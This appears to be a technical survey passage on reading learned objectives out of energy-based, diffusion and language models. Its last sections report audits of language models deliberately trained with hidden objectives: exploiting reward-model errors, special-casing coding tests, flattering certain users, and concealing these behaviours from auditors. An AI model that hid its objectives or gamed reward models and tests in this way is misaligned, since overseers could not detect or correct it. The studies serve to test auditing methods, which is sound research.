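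With τ = 0.2, the energy has a minimum at each memory, but with τ = 2 its only minimum is at 0, a blend of the two memories that was never stored, like the blurred giraffe. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, each update weights every memory by its similarity to the current state and adds up the weighted memories. An inspector can therefore use the weights in the formula to tell whether a result comes from one memory or several.

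The same work examines when energy minima match training examples. Diffusion models, treated as energy-based models, were trained on points from a circle. With two training points, the model stored each as a separate minimum. With about nine, it also had minima where there were no data. With 1,000, the low-energy region was a continuous ring. Image models went through the same stages as the training set grew. They first reproduced training images, then generated some new patterns repeatedly, and finally produced mostly new and varied images.

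Matching energy minima to training examples is therefore most informative when a model has memorised its data. Once a model generalises well, its low-energy region includes many outputs that match no single example, so an inspector needs a description of the whole region. The shape of the energy helps partly, because generalised images lie in flatter regions than memorised ones. But the repeated new patterns lie in steep valleys much like those of memorised images, so an inspector cannot identify spurious minima from steepness alone.

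Hoover and colleagues introduced the Energy Transformer in 2023. It updates the internal vectors for all tokens by moving them downhill on an associative-memory energy. In a small Sudoku experiment, Zhao and Tang trained a network with this architecture and drew 16 candidate solutions for each of 2,048 puzzles. Using a single candidate per puzzle solved 1,351 puzzles. Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy solved 1,574, the same number as choosing the one with the highest network confidence. The energy was therefore no better for choosing solutions than confidence, which can be computed without this architecture.

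In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2026) slightly modified the standard GPT design so that inference moves tokens across an energy landscape. They prove that this movement becomes gradient descent under certain conditions. An inspector would need to check those conditions before assuming the model's steps lower its energy.

### Whether anyone recovered the rules

The studies of Energy-Based Reasoners, Energy-Based Transformers and the Energy Transformer used the energy to guide a search or to choose among answers. They did not recover a puzzle's rules from inside the network. Even the finding about detours showed one faulty preference, not the conditions that a valid path must meet.

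Researchers have recovered rules from learned energies that have a simpler form. Sudoku's rules require 810 pairs of cells to hold different digits. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023) describes a model that learned a table of costs for each pair of cells, where a positive cost for equal digits means the two cells must differ. With one training method, the tables contained all 810 rules. The researchers then turned the costs into yes-or-no constraints and could list every solution to every puzzle in a test set of puzzles with several solutions.

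Networks trained with a second method left out some of the 810 rules but still solved every test puzzle. At least 162 of the rules are redundant because they follow from the others, and which ones a network left out depended on its random starting weights. An inspector can therefore find different lists of rules in two correct networks, even though both lists allow exactly the same grids.

*SATNet* (2019) introduced a network layer that represents logical constraints with adjustable weights. The layer learned Sudoku from examples, without being given the rules or the layout of the grid, and solved 98.3 per cent of test boards. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023) later decoded the learned weights into a logical formula made of weighted clauses, where the best answer is the one that satisfies clauses with the greatest total weight. The researchers verified that the formula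 was equivalent to the human-written rules, but for the more general form of this check they had to add the rule that a cell holds at most one digit by hand.

They also found that the network's wrong answers always had a lower total weight than the correct ones, so the network had learned to score the correct grids higher, but its approximate search had failed to find them. The same comparison would show whether the remaining errors of an Energy-Based Reasoner, or of Logical Intelligence's Kona, come from the energy or from the search.

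The decoded formula was so large that two standard solvers could neither verify its general equivalence nor find a counterexample within hours. A computer can calculate with the formula and check it, but a person would not learn the rules of Sudoku by reading it. The tables of pairwise costs are easier to read because people chose a form that suits Sudoku, where every rule concerns two cells. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) presents a solver with a similar form. Its energy is built from learned costs on single cells and between cells, so people could try to read its rules in the same way.

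Engineers can also separate requirements before training. Dai and Du explain that adding separately learned energies combines their requirements, and they show faces generated from several energies, each learned for a single attribute. Ideally, each energy is zero when an output meets its requirement and large otherwise, so the sum is low only for outputs that meet them all. If engineers built a Sudoku solver this way, an inspector could tell from a high column energy that the model treats the column rule as broken. But the label "column" would come from the engineers who chose the training data for that energy, and the energy could still be wrong about the rule, like the network trained on rows of queens.

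## Reading preferences out of diffusion models

An Energy-Based Reasoner computes an energy and differentiates it to find which way to move. Most diffusion models output only the score, a vector that gives the direction to move, so an inspector who wants to know how strongly a model favours one output over another has to calculate this from the score vectors.

### When the arrows have no energy behind them

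The arrows of a trained network, unlike those of a true score, need not add up to the same total along every route. Take the field

(−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x)

on a plane. The part (−x, −y) is the exact score of a standard Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution centred on the origin with variance 1 in each direction. The remainder, (−0.1y, 0.1x), pushes every point gently anticlockwise.

Langevin sampling repeatedly moves a point a small step along the arrow and adds random noise. With this field it still produces a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian's density is the same all the way round any circle centred on the origin, so the anticlockwise part of the arrows moves points round the circle without changing the density. But this field is not the gradient of any energy. A gradient adds up to zero round any closed loop, but this field adds up to 0.1 × 2π ≈ 0.63 round the unit circle, because the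 inward part of the arrows contributes nothing and the anticlockwise part contributes 0.1 per unit of length.

Suppose an inspector adds up the arrows along a path from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The total is +0.31 over the top of the unit circle and −0.31 underneath, yet the sampler produces outputs near the two points equally often. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a field implies preferences that run in a circle. With three evenly spaced points on the unit circle, each looks 0.21 better than the one before it, all the way round. This contradiction appears only when someone reads the arrows as the slopes of a reward. The model's output probabilities are ordinary numbers, so they cannot rank points in a circle.

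Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models*, worked out when an extra component r is harmless. If p is the true density, adding r to its score leaves the samples and their probabilities unchanged whenever

∇·r + r·∇log p = 0.

The anticlockwise push meets this condition because it neither spreads points out nor moves them towards higher or lower density. Horvat and Pfister also prove that any reasonably well-behaved field splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a component that meets the condition. Sampling is exact if and only if the gradient part equals the true score. A model can therefore sample perfectly without having an energy. Nor does having an energy guarantee good samples, since the field (−2x, −2y) is a gradient but produces a Gaussian with half the correct variance.

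The usual training loss penalises both harmful and harmless errors. In the example, the anticlockwise push adds 0.02 to the average squared error but does not harm the samples. An inspector cannot easily tell the two apart in a real model, because the condition for being harmless involves the true score, which nobody has.

The extra, non-gradient component can mislead anyone who uses the arrows to study the data. Horvat and Pfister trained models on points from a flat two-dimensional sheet inside a five-dimensional space, then tracked how small changes to the starting noise grew or shrank during generation. Changes that lead off the sheet should die away, so the number that survive should equal the number of directions in which the data vary. Two survived in a model built as a gradient, which is correct, but all five survived in an unconstrained model, as if the data filled the whole space.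 In further tests on spheres and other shapes, neither a larger network nor a penalty on the non-gradient component fixed the error. Their proof that the gradient version works needs an assumption they call strong, and the experiments are small, but the experiments show that a model can produce correct samples and still have incorrect local slopes.

### Getting a number back

An inspector who only wants the probability of a complete output doesn't need an energy. Diffusion models can generate without random noise after the starting point, by following a velocity field f̃ from pure noise at time 1 to a clean output at time 0. The log-probability of the output is then

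log p(x₀) = log p(x₁) + ∫ ∇·f̃ dt,

where the integral runs along the path from time 0 to time 1 and adds up how much the flow spreads nearby points apart. The formula works for any smooth field, whether or not it is a gradient, and gives the probability of what this sampler actually produces. It takes many runs of the network for each output, and in practice engineers estimate the spreading term with random vectors. An auditor with two diffusion models could subtract their log-probabilities for the same image, just as with two language models. The result would have the familiar weakness that likelihoods tend to favour smooth, simple images.

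Engineers who want a landscape they can query cheaply can build the model around an energy from the start. Earlier tests found the images about as good, but Thornton, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, found such training unstable and the results worse. Their alternative starts with an ordinary trained diffusion model, the teacher, and fits an energy E to its score s by minimising

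average of ‖∇E(x, t) + s(x, t)‖²,

where t is the noise level. This is a projection: it finds the gradient field closest to the teacher's arrows. Applied to the worked field, it would discard the anticlockwise push and return the Gaussian's energy, (x² + y²)/2. The researchers built the new network around a copy of the teacher and started from the teacher's weights, which made training much faster.

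The table compares image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

| Image set | Ordinary diffusion model | Energy trained directly | Distilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.21 | 6.17 | 3.01 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.89 | 2.87 | 2.60 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 2.35 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.64 |

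Using an explicit energy therefore still lowers quality somewhat, though hardly at all on one set of faces. Thornton and colleagues also used the energy's value to steer generation. For each of five descriptions, such as "smiling old man", they generated 128 images while repeatedly favouring candidates with low energy. An automatic score for how well the images matched the description rose in all five cases, for example from 0.53 to 0.63 for a blonde woman with lipstick. The energy therefore helps identify which images are typical of a description, at least among candidates the model itself produces.

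They observe that well-trained scores are already nearly gradients, except when almost no noise remains. That exception matters because an inspector mostly wants to compare clean outputs. They also warn that a model trained on scores can learn the wrong proportions between separate clusters of data. The arrows inside each cluster may be right while the relative depth of the clusters is wrong, and for the delivery robot that relative depth is the preference for paths over lawns.

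Halmos and Hanin (2026), in *The Score Hamiltonian*, propose a different way to obtain a density from a field S that may not be a gradient. They build an operator of the kind physicists use for quantum systems,

H = −∇² + ½∇·S + ¼‖S‖²,

and find its lowest-energy state, whose square is a density. If S is a true score, the lowest energy is zero and the density is exact. Otherwise the lowest energy is positive and measures the rotation. For the worked field, the calculation gives a Gaussian with variance 0.995 and a lowest energy of 0.005. An inspector would thus get a nearly correct density together with a warning that the arrows do not quite fit together. Halmos and Hanin trained a model on samples from the ground state of a hydrogen atom, and the operator predicted the energies of five excited states to within about 0.005. Their other tests are similarly small, and finding the lowest state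 for a large image model would be far harder.

Requiring a learned field to be the gradient of an energy can also make a simple pattern harder to read. Berman, Blickhan and Peherstorfer (2026), in *Leveraging Gauge Freedom for Learning Non-Gradient Population Dynamics of Stochastic Systems*, consider clusters of points that rotate steadily round a circle. Snapshots of the clusters only partly determine the velocity field. A plain rotation fits them, and so does a gradient field, but the function behind that gradient is highly irregular, so "everything turns anticlockwise" is a better description of the motion than any energy. The paper studies motion over time, where the true field may well rotate, whereas an exact score is always a gradient.

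### Extracting a reward from two models

In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) extracted a reward directly from diffusion models, and they believe they were the first to do so. They start from a base model, which generates undirected or poor behaviour, and an expert model, which generates behaviour that is good by some unknown standard. They then look for the reward that would turn the base model into the expert.

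Diffusion models make this question precise because engineers can steer them with guidance. At each denoising step, they add the gradient of some function ρ(x, t) to the model's score, which pushes the output towards higher values of ρ. Nuti and colleagues define the relative reward as the ρ that converts the base model's denoising process into the expert's. They prove that only one correction to the arrows reproduces the whole process, namely the difference between the two models' arrows. With exact scores this difference is a gradient:

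∇ρ(x, t) = s_expert(x, t) − s_base(x, t).

At each noise level, ρ is then unique up to an added constant, which affects no comparison. Real networks' arrows may not come from any energy, so no exact ρ may exist. The researchers therefore define the relative reward through the closest gradient field, and they train a network ρ_θ to approach it by minimising

average of ‖∇ρ_θ(x, t) − (s_expert(x, t) − s_base(x, t))‖²

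over noised examples and noise levels. They need no simulator, and they never have to train an agent to test a candidate reward, as most inverse reinforcement learning does. To get a reward for single moments of a plan, they make ρ_θ the average of a smaller network's outputs for each state and action.

When no noise remains, the relative reward is the log-ratio of the two models plus a constant. For the delivery robot before and after fine-tuning, a perfect relative reward would therefore show the lawn penalty of 2. With noise, this gap between plans A and B can shrink. If the plans are points on a plane, as before, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, noised versions of A and B overlap so much that the gap falls to 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap is the full 2 again, but nine tenths of it builds up between 45 and 70 per cent of the way from A to B, and only about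 one noised plan in 40 lands in that strip. With even less noise, practically none do, and the reward network has almost no data from which to learn the size of the gap. This is the problem of separate clusters again, and it is worst for the clean outputs an inspector would want to compare.

The first experiments used a ball that rolls through a maze. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trips with random starts and goals, and eight expert models, each on trips to a single fixed goal. They extracted a reward for each of the 32 experts with five random seeds, plotted each reward as a heat map of the maze, and checked whether it peaked at the expert's true goal. It did in 78 per cent of cases, with almost no difference between simple and complicated mazes. A simple classifier that saw only the extracted reward could tell expert trips from base trips 84 per cent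 of the time on average, but only 65 per cent of the time for the worst expert.

This is a fair test against a known answer, because the method received no information about the goals. However, an auditor who trusted the peak would have named the wrong goal in more than one case in five. The mazes were also a favourable setting, since each goal is a place that a person can see on a map.

In experiments with running robots, the researchers tested whether the extracted reward could improve a weak base model by guiding it. They compared the reward with a discriminator, a network of the same design trained to tell base behaviour from expert behaviour.

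| Model being steered | Unsteered | Discriminator | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base model, mean of three robots | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Medium model not used in the extraction | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

The largest gain for the weak model was on a two-legged walker, whose score rose from 28.2 to 38.4. The second row is more interesting, because a reward that helps a model it was not fitted to reflects more than a quirk of the original pair. For one of the three robots, however, the discriminator helped the medium model slightly more.

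The last experiment compared Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with a variant designed to avoid violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing pictures. The researchers used prompts written to provoke such pictures. The extracted reward distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90 per cent accuracy. In sampled batches, the images with the highest reward were harmless and those with the lowest usually were not.

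The safer variant has the same weights as the original and differs only in its sampling procedure, which steers images away from a written list of unwanted concepts. The method therefore recovered the effect of something people had already specified, and the researchers knew what to look for in the images. The accuracy figure also measures how well the reward distinguishes the two models' images, rather than how well it identifies harmful ones.

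The method's main limits for an audit are that it needs two models and, like the log-ratio in language models, misses any preference they share. It also produces another neural network. That network is smaller and gives one number per input, so people can map it or sort outputs by it, but working out why it gives a picture a low reward is the same problem as with any learned energy.

### Extracting a reward from one model

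Later work tries to do without the second model, at the price of an assumption about the expert. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, a robot's policy is a diffusion model that generates an action a for a state s. Ji and colleagues assume that the expert who supplied the demonstrations chose actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

Here Q is the value of an action, including the later rewards it leads to, and α sets how strictly the expert preferred better actions. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s), so

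∇Q(s, a) = α × score.

The assumption replaces the base model, in effect comparing the expert with an agent that picks actions at random. Adding up the arrows recovers Q up to an unknown amount c(s) for each state. An inspector can therefore rank actions within a state but cannot tell which states the policy favors, much as a language model's probabilities can't be used to rank prompts.

Ji and colleagues train a new kind of policy, EnergyFlow, whose vector field is by construction the gradient of an energy function, rather than extracting this function from an ordinary policy. EnergyFlow succeeded on 93.8 per cent of trials across five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent for a standard diffusion policy, so the explicit energy did not reduce performance here. Its advantage was larger on tasks with altered starting positions.

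The researchers then used the energy as a reward to train new agents. With the raw energy, agents stayed in familiar states and stopped improving. When the researchers subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in each state, which removes c(s), agents did nearly as well as with a detailed reward written for the task. This is evidence that the energy ranks actions sensibly. But the raw energy is a poor guide to the policy's objective, because much of its variation between states was meaningless.

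If every vector the model learns is within η of the true one, the estimated preference gap between two actions is off by at most η times the distance between them. Ji and colleagues call this condition mild because a neural network's output changes smoothly with its input. But smoothly changing vectors can still be inaccurate, and they may be badly wrong far from any demonstration.

The closest thing so far to extraction from a single ordinary model is a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. It takes a standard diffusion policy trained on demonstrations and makes the same assumption about the expert. It has three stages:

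1. Train a network Q so that its slopes match the policy's arrows, with an extra term that places demonstrated actions above slightly altered ones. From Q, estimate V(s), the overall value of each state.
2. Choose the missing amount b(s) for each state.
3. Recover the immediate reward as r = Q(s, a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′)), where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. In practice the researchers estimate V again after adding b.

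The third stage separates what is rewarding in itself from what merely leads to reward, which an energy over actions does not do. The separation depends on b, which enters the reward as b(s) − γb(s′), a potential shaping term that no amount of behaviour can determine. The method picks the b that keeps rewards small along the recorded trips and sets the value of finished tasks to zero. These are sensible conventions rather than facts about the policy, though the recovered rewards were consistently worse without b.

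The researchers compared the recovered rewards with the true ones on six tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand that turns a pen. The correlation averaged 0.77 across the tasks, and the correlation between rankings averaged 0.85. The best averages among eight competing methods were 0.69 and 0.76. The kitchen was the hardest, with a correlation of 0.67.

These are the best results for any reward read from a single diffusion policy, and the reward ranks situations well. They are less direct evidence about audits. The method needs the demonstrations as well as the policy, and its results got worse with fewer demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also score it on whether it finds the reward behind the expert's behaviour. Nobody has given the policy a preference that differs from the expert's, such as for one side of the maze, and checked whether the method recovers the policy's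 preference or the expert's. The term that favours demonstrated actions would pull the result towards the expert's preference.

### Features inside image models

Researchers can also examine a diffusion model's internal activity, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. If a feature is active only for striped surfaces, for example, researchers can label it, then turn it up or down to test whether it has the effect the label suggests.

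*One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, an image generator that needs only one or a few denoising steps. Switching on single features during generation changed the pictures in ways people could describe, and different blocks of the network specialised in different kinds of feature. The same features also worked without further training in a four-step version and in the many-step SDXL base model. This transfer is a stronger result than persuasive labels for one network, because an interpretation that also holds in a related model is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Other researchers have used similar features to remove concepts from image models.

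A model with many denoising steps gives the inspector more to explain. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion runs the same network at every step and, when guidance is used, runs it both with and without the prompt. A feature may therefore matter early and be irrelevant later. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) followed features through the steps, which is impossible in a one-step model. Earlier studies found that the coarse layout of an image appears in the first steps, so an inspector can see the composition before the details form, while it is still easy to change.

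Labelled features do not yet let an inspector read off a model's objective. A feature for blood shows that the model can represent blood, but not whether it tends to add blood to pictures when nobody asks for it. To find that out, an inspector would have to count how often the feature activates on neutral prompts and compare the count with that for the training images, or simply look at the generated pictures.

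### Diffusion models that write text

Diffusion language models offer a cleaner comparison with ordinary language models, because both produce text. In the common kind, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and fills in some of them at each step. Because tokens are discrete, the model gives probabilities for each blank instead of a vector field to integrate.

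Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison in *DLM-Scope*. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features at six depths of two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and of two ordinary models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. For the diffusion models they trained one autoencoder on hidden positions and another on visible ones.

The researchers tested how faithful the features are by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. In ordinary models, predictions nearly always get worse, but in the early layers of the diffusion models, a reconstruction from few features improved them slightly. The reconstruction may remove noise that the blanks introduce. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that the autoencoder loses little information in those layers. The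 researchers also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active, and they report that many descriptions passed this test.

The largest difference was in steering. The researchers added a feature's direction to the activations, then scored the text by its increase in expressing the feature's concept plus 0.3 times its improvement in fluency. The table gives the overall score for Qwen and for the better of Dream's two autoencoders.

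| Layer | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream was easier to steer at five of the six depths, and by a wide margin at the last. The researchers matched text length and the range of steering strengths, but they steered Dream at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, whereas an ordinary model is steered during a single left-to-right pass. Repeated steering helps someone who wants to control the text, but it doesn't show that Dream's features are easier to find or understand.

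Other work has traced how these models recall facts, though not how they represent preferences. In causal tracing, researchers damage the input, restore one internal state at a time and measure how much of the correct answer returns. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied this to LLaDA and then repeated it on Dream with 432 examples. Early layers retrieved information at the words naming the subject, attention in later layers passed it on, and the blank mattered only in the last few layers. Every stage appeared in both models despite their different training data and architectures, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to one of them.

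*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) calls mechanistic work on such models "still emerging", and *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines a question as basic as whether a diffusion language model internally represents how far its denoising has progressed.

### What denoising offers an inspector

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which fill in blanks naturally suit interpretability. The blank token gives a neutral baseline for measuring how much a word matters, and because the model can write in any order, an inspector can fix one part of a text and let the model complete the rest. For the delivery robot, an auditor could write "night" in the second position and see which route the model prefers. With an ordinary language model that writes the route first, the auditor would have to compute the answer from the probabilities of complete plans.

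That calculation is trivial for two tokens but can take a lot of compute for a long text, so this is a gain. Models vary in how much they use this freedom. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that LLaDA tends to write almost from left to right, because it keeps the tokens it is most confident about and those usually come next in the sentence. Dream is more flexible about order.

Because a diffusion model can write tokens in any order, it may not give a plan a single probability. An exact model of the robot's plans gives plan A a probability of 0.67 whichever token it writes first, but a trained network is only approximate. If it gave "path" a probability of 0.80 after "day", where the exact value is 0.73, plan A would have a probability of 0.73 in that order and still 0.67 in the other. This is the discrete counterpart of arrows that add up differently along different routes. An ordinary language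 model always uses the same order, so it gives each plan only one probability.

Objectives have so far been harder to read out of diffusion models than out of autoregressive transformers. A transformer's log-probability for a given text takes one pass to compute, and the log-ratio between two transformers requires no third network. Getting similar quantities from a diffusion model requires an integral along a path, a distilled energy or a separately trained reward. Denoising does help with intervention, since it exposes unfinished outputs and allows many small corrections. It is unclear whether this would help an auditor find a hidden preference, because published work on diffusion language models has focused on steering known concepts and tracing known facts. Most attempts to find deliberately hidden objectives have used autoregressive models.

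## Language models with deliberately planted objectives

Researchers can test an audit fairly by training an objective into a model and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it. Such experiments on language models are the best-controlled evidence on how well anyone can find a learned objective.

### A model trained to please reward models

Developers often score a language model's responses with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective that was more than a list of habits. The language model was meant to produce whatever reward models rate highly, even if users would not want it.

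The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate and giving lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote fake paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that reported these errors as established findings. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then fine-tuned it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning, and left out the other five.

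The five omitted errors, like the blue doors in the maze example, tested whether the model had learned more than 47 habits. A model with only those habits would ignore the omitted errors, but this one exploited them far more often than it had before fine-tuning. It also exploited errors first described in a prompt. If one of several news articles reported that reward models favour code blocks, the model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer about a different article. It did this less when the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians or other groups. Models that had not been trained on the fake documents showed much less of this behaviour.

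Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including some that did not appear in training. This definition is behavioural, so an audit can succeed without showing that the model computes a criterion internally.

The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret. One of the 52 invented errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit flaws in training. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to extract the secret.

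### Four teams look for the objective

Four teams then investigated the model. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was a fake one about reward models. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself exploited errors in reward models. It also had to list more than 90 per cent of those errors.

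| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Forced openings, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | Forced openings, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find the objective | Over 70 |

The times measure how long each team took to discover the fake documents, after which the rest was easy. A single researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with worrying behaviours and looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active. One feature was most active on training texts about reward-model errors, and those texts were the fake documents.

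Teams 2 and 3 used prefills, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Team 3 began answers with a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, and the team planned to search the training data for those terms. It found the documents slightly before that search because the model that wrote them kept reusing the same fictional names, which was an accident of the experiment.

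Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for flattery, but it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as developers having trained each odd habit directly. The teams with access to the data could see that the fine-tuning examples did not contain all the habits.

With only four teams of different sizes, the times are weak evidence about which tools are best. The clearest difference is between the teams that had training data and the one that did not. Team 3 succeeded without looking inside the model, although it had access to the weights.

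### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

Team 1's quick success may be weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data with a small, separate model that compares the meanings of texts. The 20th closest match was a fake document. The search did not use the model under audit, so the feature that Team 1 found may have detected only that the sentence and the documents were about similar things.

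The autoencoders did better where the wording gave no such clue. A recipe with unnecessary chocolate does not resemble an article about reward models, and searching with such examples usually failed, but the autoencoders' features still connected the two. The researchers also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Of the 83 features active on more than 90 per cent of these markers, two concerned reward-model errors. This suggests that the model connected the topic with its own role, although the researchers thought of looking there only after seeing one of these features.

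The researchers also strengthened and weakened features to test whether they caused the behaviour. The features about reward-model errors had large effects, but strengthening them made some behaviours less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. An auditor could therefore find that a feature affected a behaviour without understanding how.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Their version was less likely to reveal its planted objective. When researchers had the original model continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4 per cent of samples revealed crucial information, but the same method almost never worked on the new model.

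They also used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the fake documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, one became active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by recommending a film. It was also active on the fake documents. In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. An auditor who relied on a label made for the original model would probably have overlooked it, though the researchers did not run a blind test to check.

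### AuditBench

A human team can search for a given secret only once. *AuditBench* replaces people with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and change one tool at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues combined 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them, producing 56 models. They tested 13 sets of tools on each model, with 16 runs per set, for a total of 11,648 audits.

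To plant a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it. When they released the benchmark, they reported that models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour in about 51 per cent of test answers before any concealment training, compared with 9 per cent for models trained on conversations. The stronger form of concealment training reduced both figures to 2 per cent or less.

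| Tools given to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from the revised paper; the first release gave about 37 per cent for ordinary chat. In the three best sets of tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

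One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When the tool made the model write the user's messages, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself the same way, noticed the praise, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment.

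Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that were trained on documents and had weaker concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and had the same level of concealment. On models with stronger concealment, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had strong concealment, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

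### From evidence to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without the agent and had a language model judge whether their output would reveal the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

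The agent also had trouble forming the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. The autoencoder was more useful in another case, where features about AI regulation helped the agent discover a model's bias against such laws in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With each of two prompting tools, the agent discovered the bias in 15 runs.

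Auditors would probably have the same difficulty finding a planted objective in a model with an explicit energy function. They can already compare a language model's probabilities for any two complete answers, but they have to think of a pair that differs in the hidden behaviour. For example, if the behaviour appears only with users from Anthropic, an auditor who never thinks of such a user would not score the relevant answers with either kind of model.

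### Reading the log-ratio token by token

The log-ratio offers a way to look for a planted objective without guessing it first. Auditors who have the model from before fine-tuning can run both models on the same text and see which next tokens have become more likely. For text s and next token y, the difference between the two models' logits is

Δ(s, y) = q_new(s, y) − q_base(s, y).

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the continuation value V(s), so

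log(π_new(y | s) / π_base(y | s)) = Δ(s, y) − (V_new(s) − V_base(s)).

The last bracket is the same for every next token, so the logit difference and the log-ratio rank the tokens identically. Multiplying this log-ratio by β gives the implied reward of fine-tuning, here for one token at a time.

Suppose a text begins "The museum opens at" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Base logit | New logit | Difference | Log-ratio |
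|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.005 |
| noon | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.005 |
| chocolate | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2.995 |

The probability of "chocolate" has risen from about one in 4,000 to one in 200. The word would still rarely appear here in the model's answers, but comparing the two probabilities makes the increase obvious.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic search. Its recommended settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then reports the tokens that appear on the most lists. Because it ranks tokens only against others at the same position, the unknown constant at each position has no effect.

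They applied it to the Llama version of the model that pleases reward models. In a single pass, without any questions about the planted objective, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 errors. "Chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements ranked near the top, and one of the invented errors was a preference for answers that give an element's atomic number. The four highest-ranked tokens were all forms of "AI", which are a clue to the theme that connects the errors.

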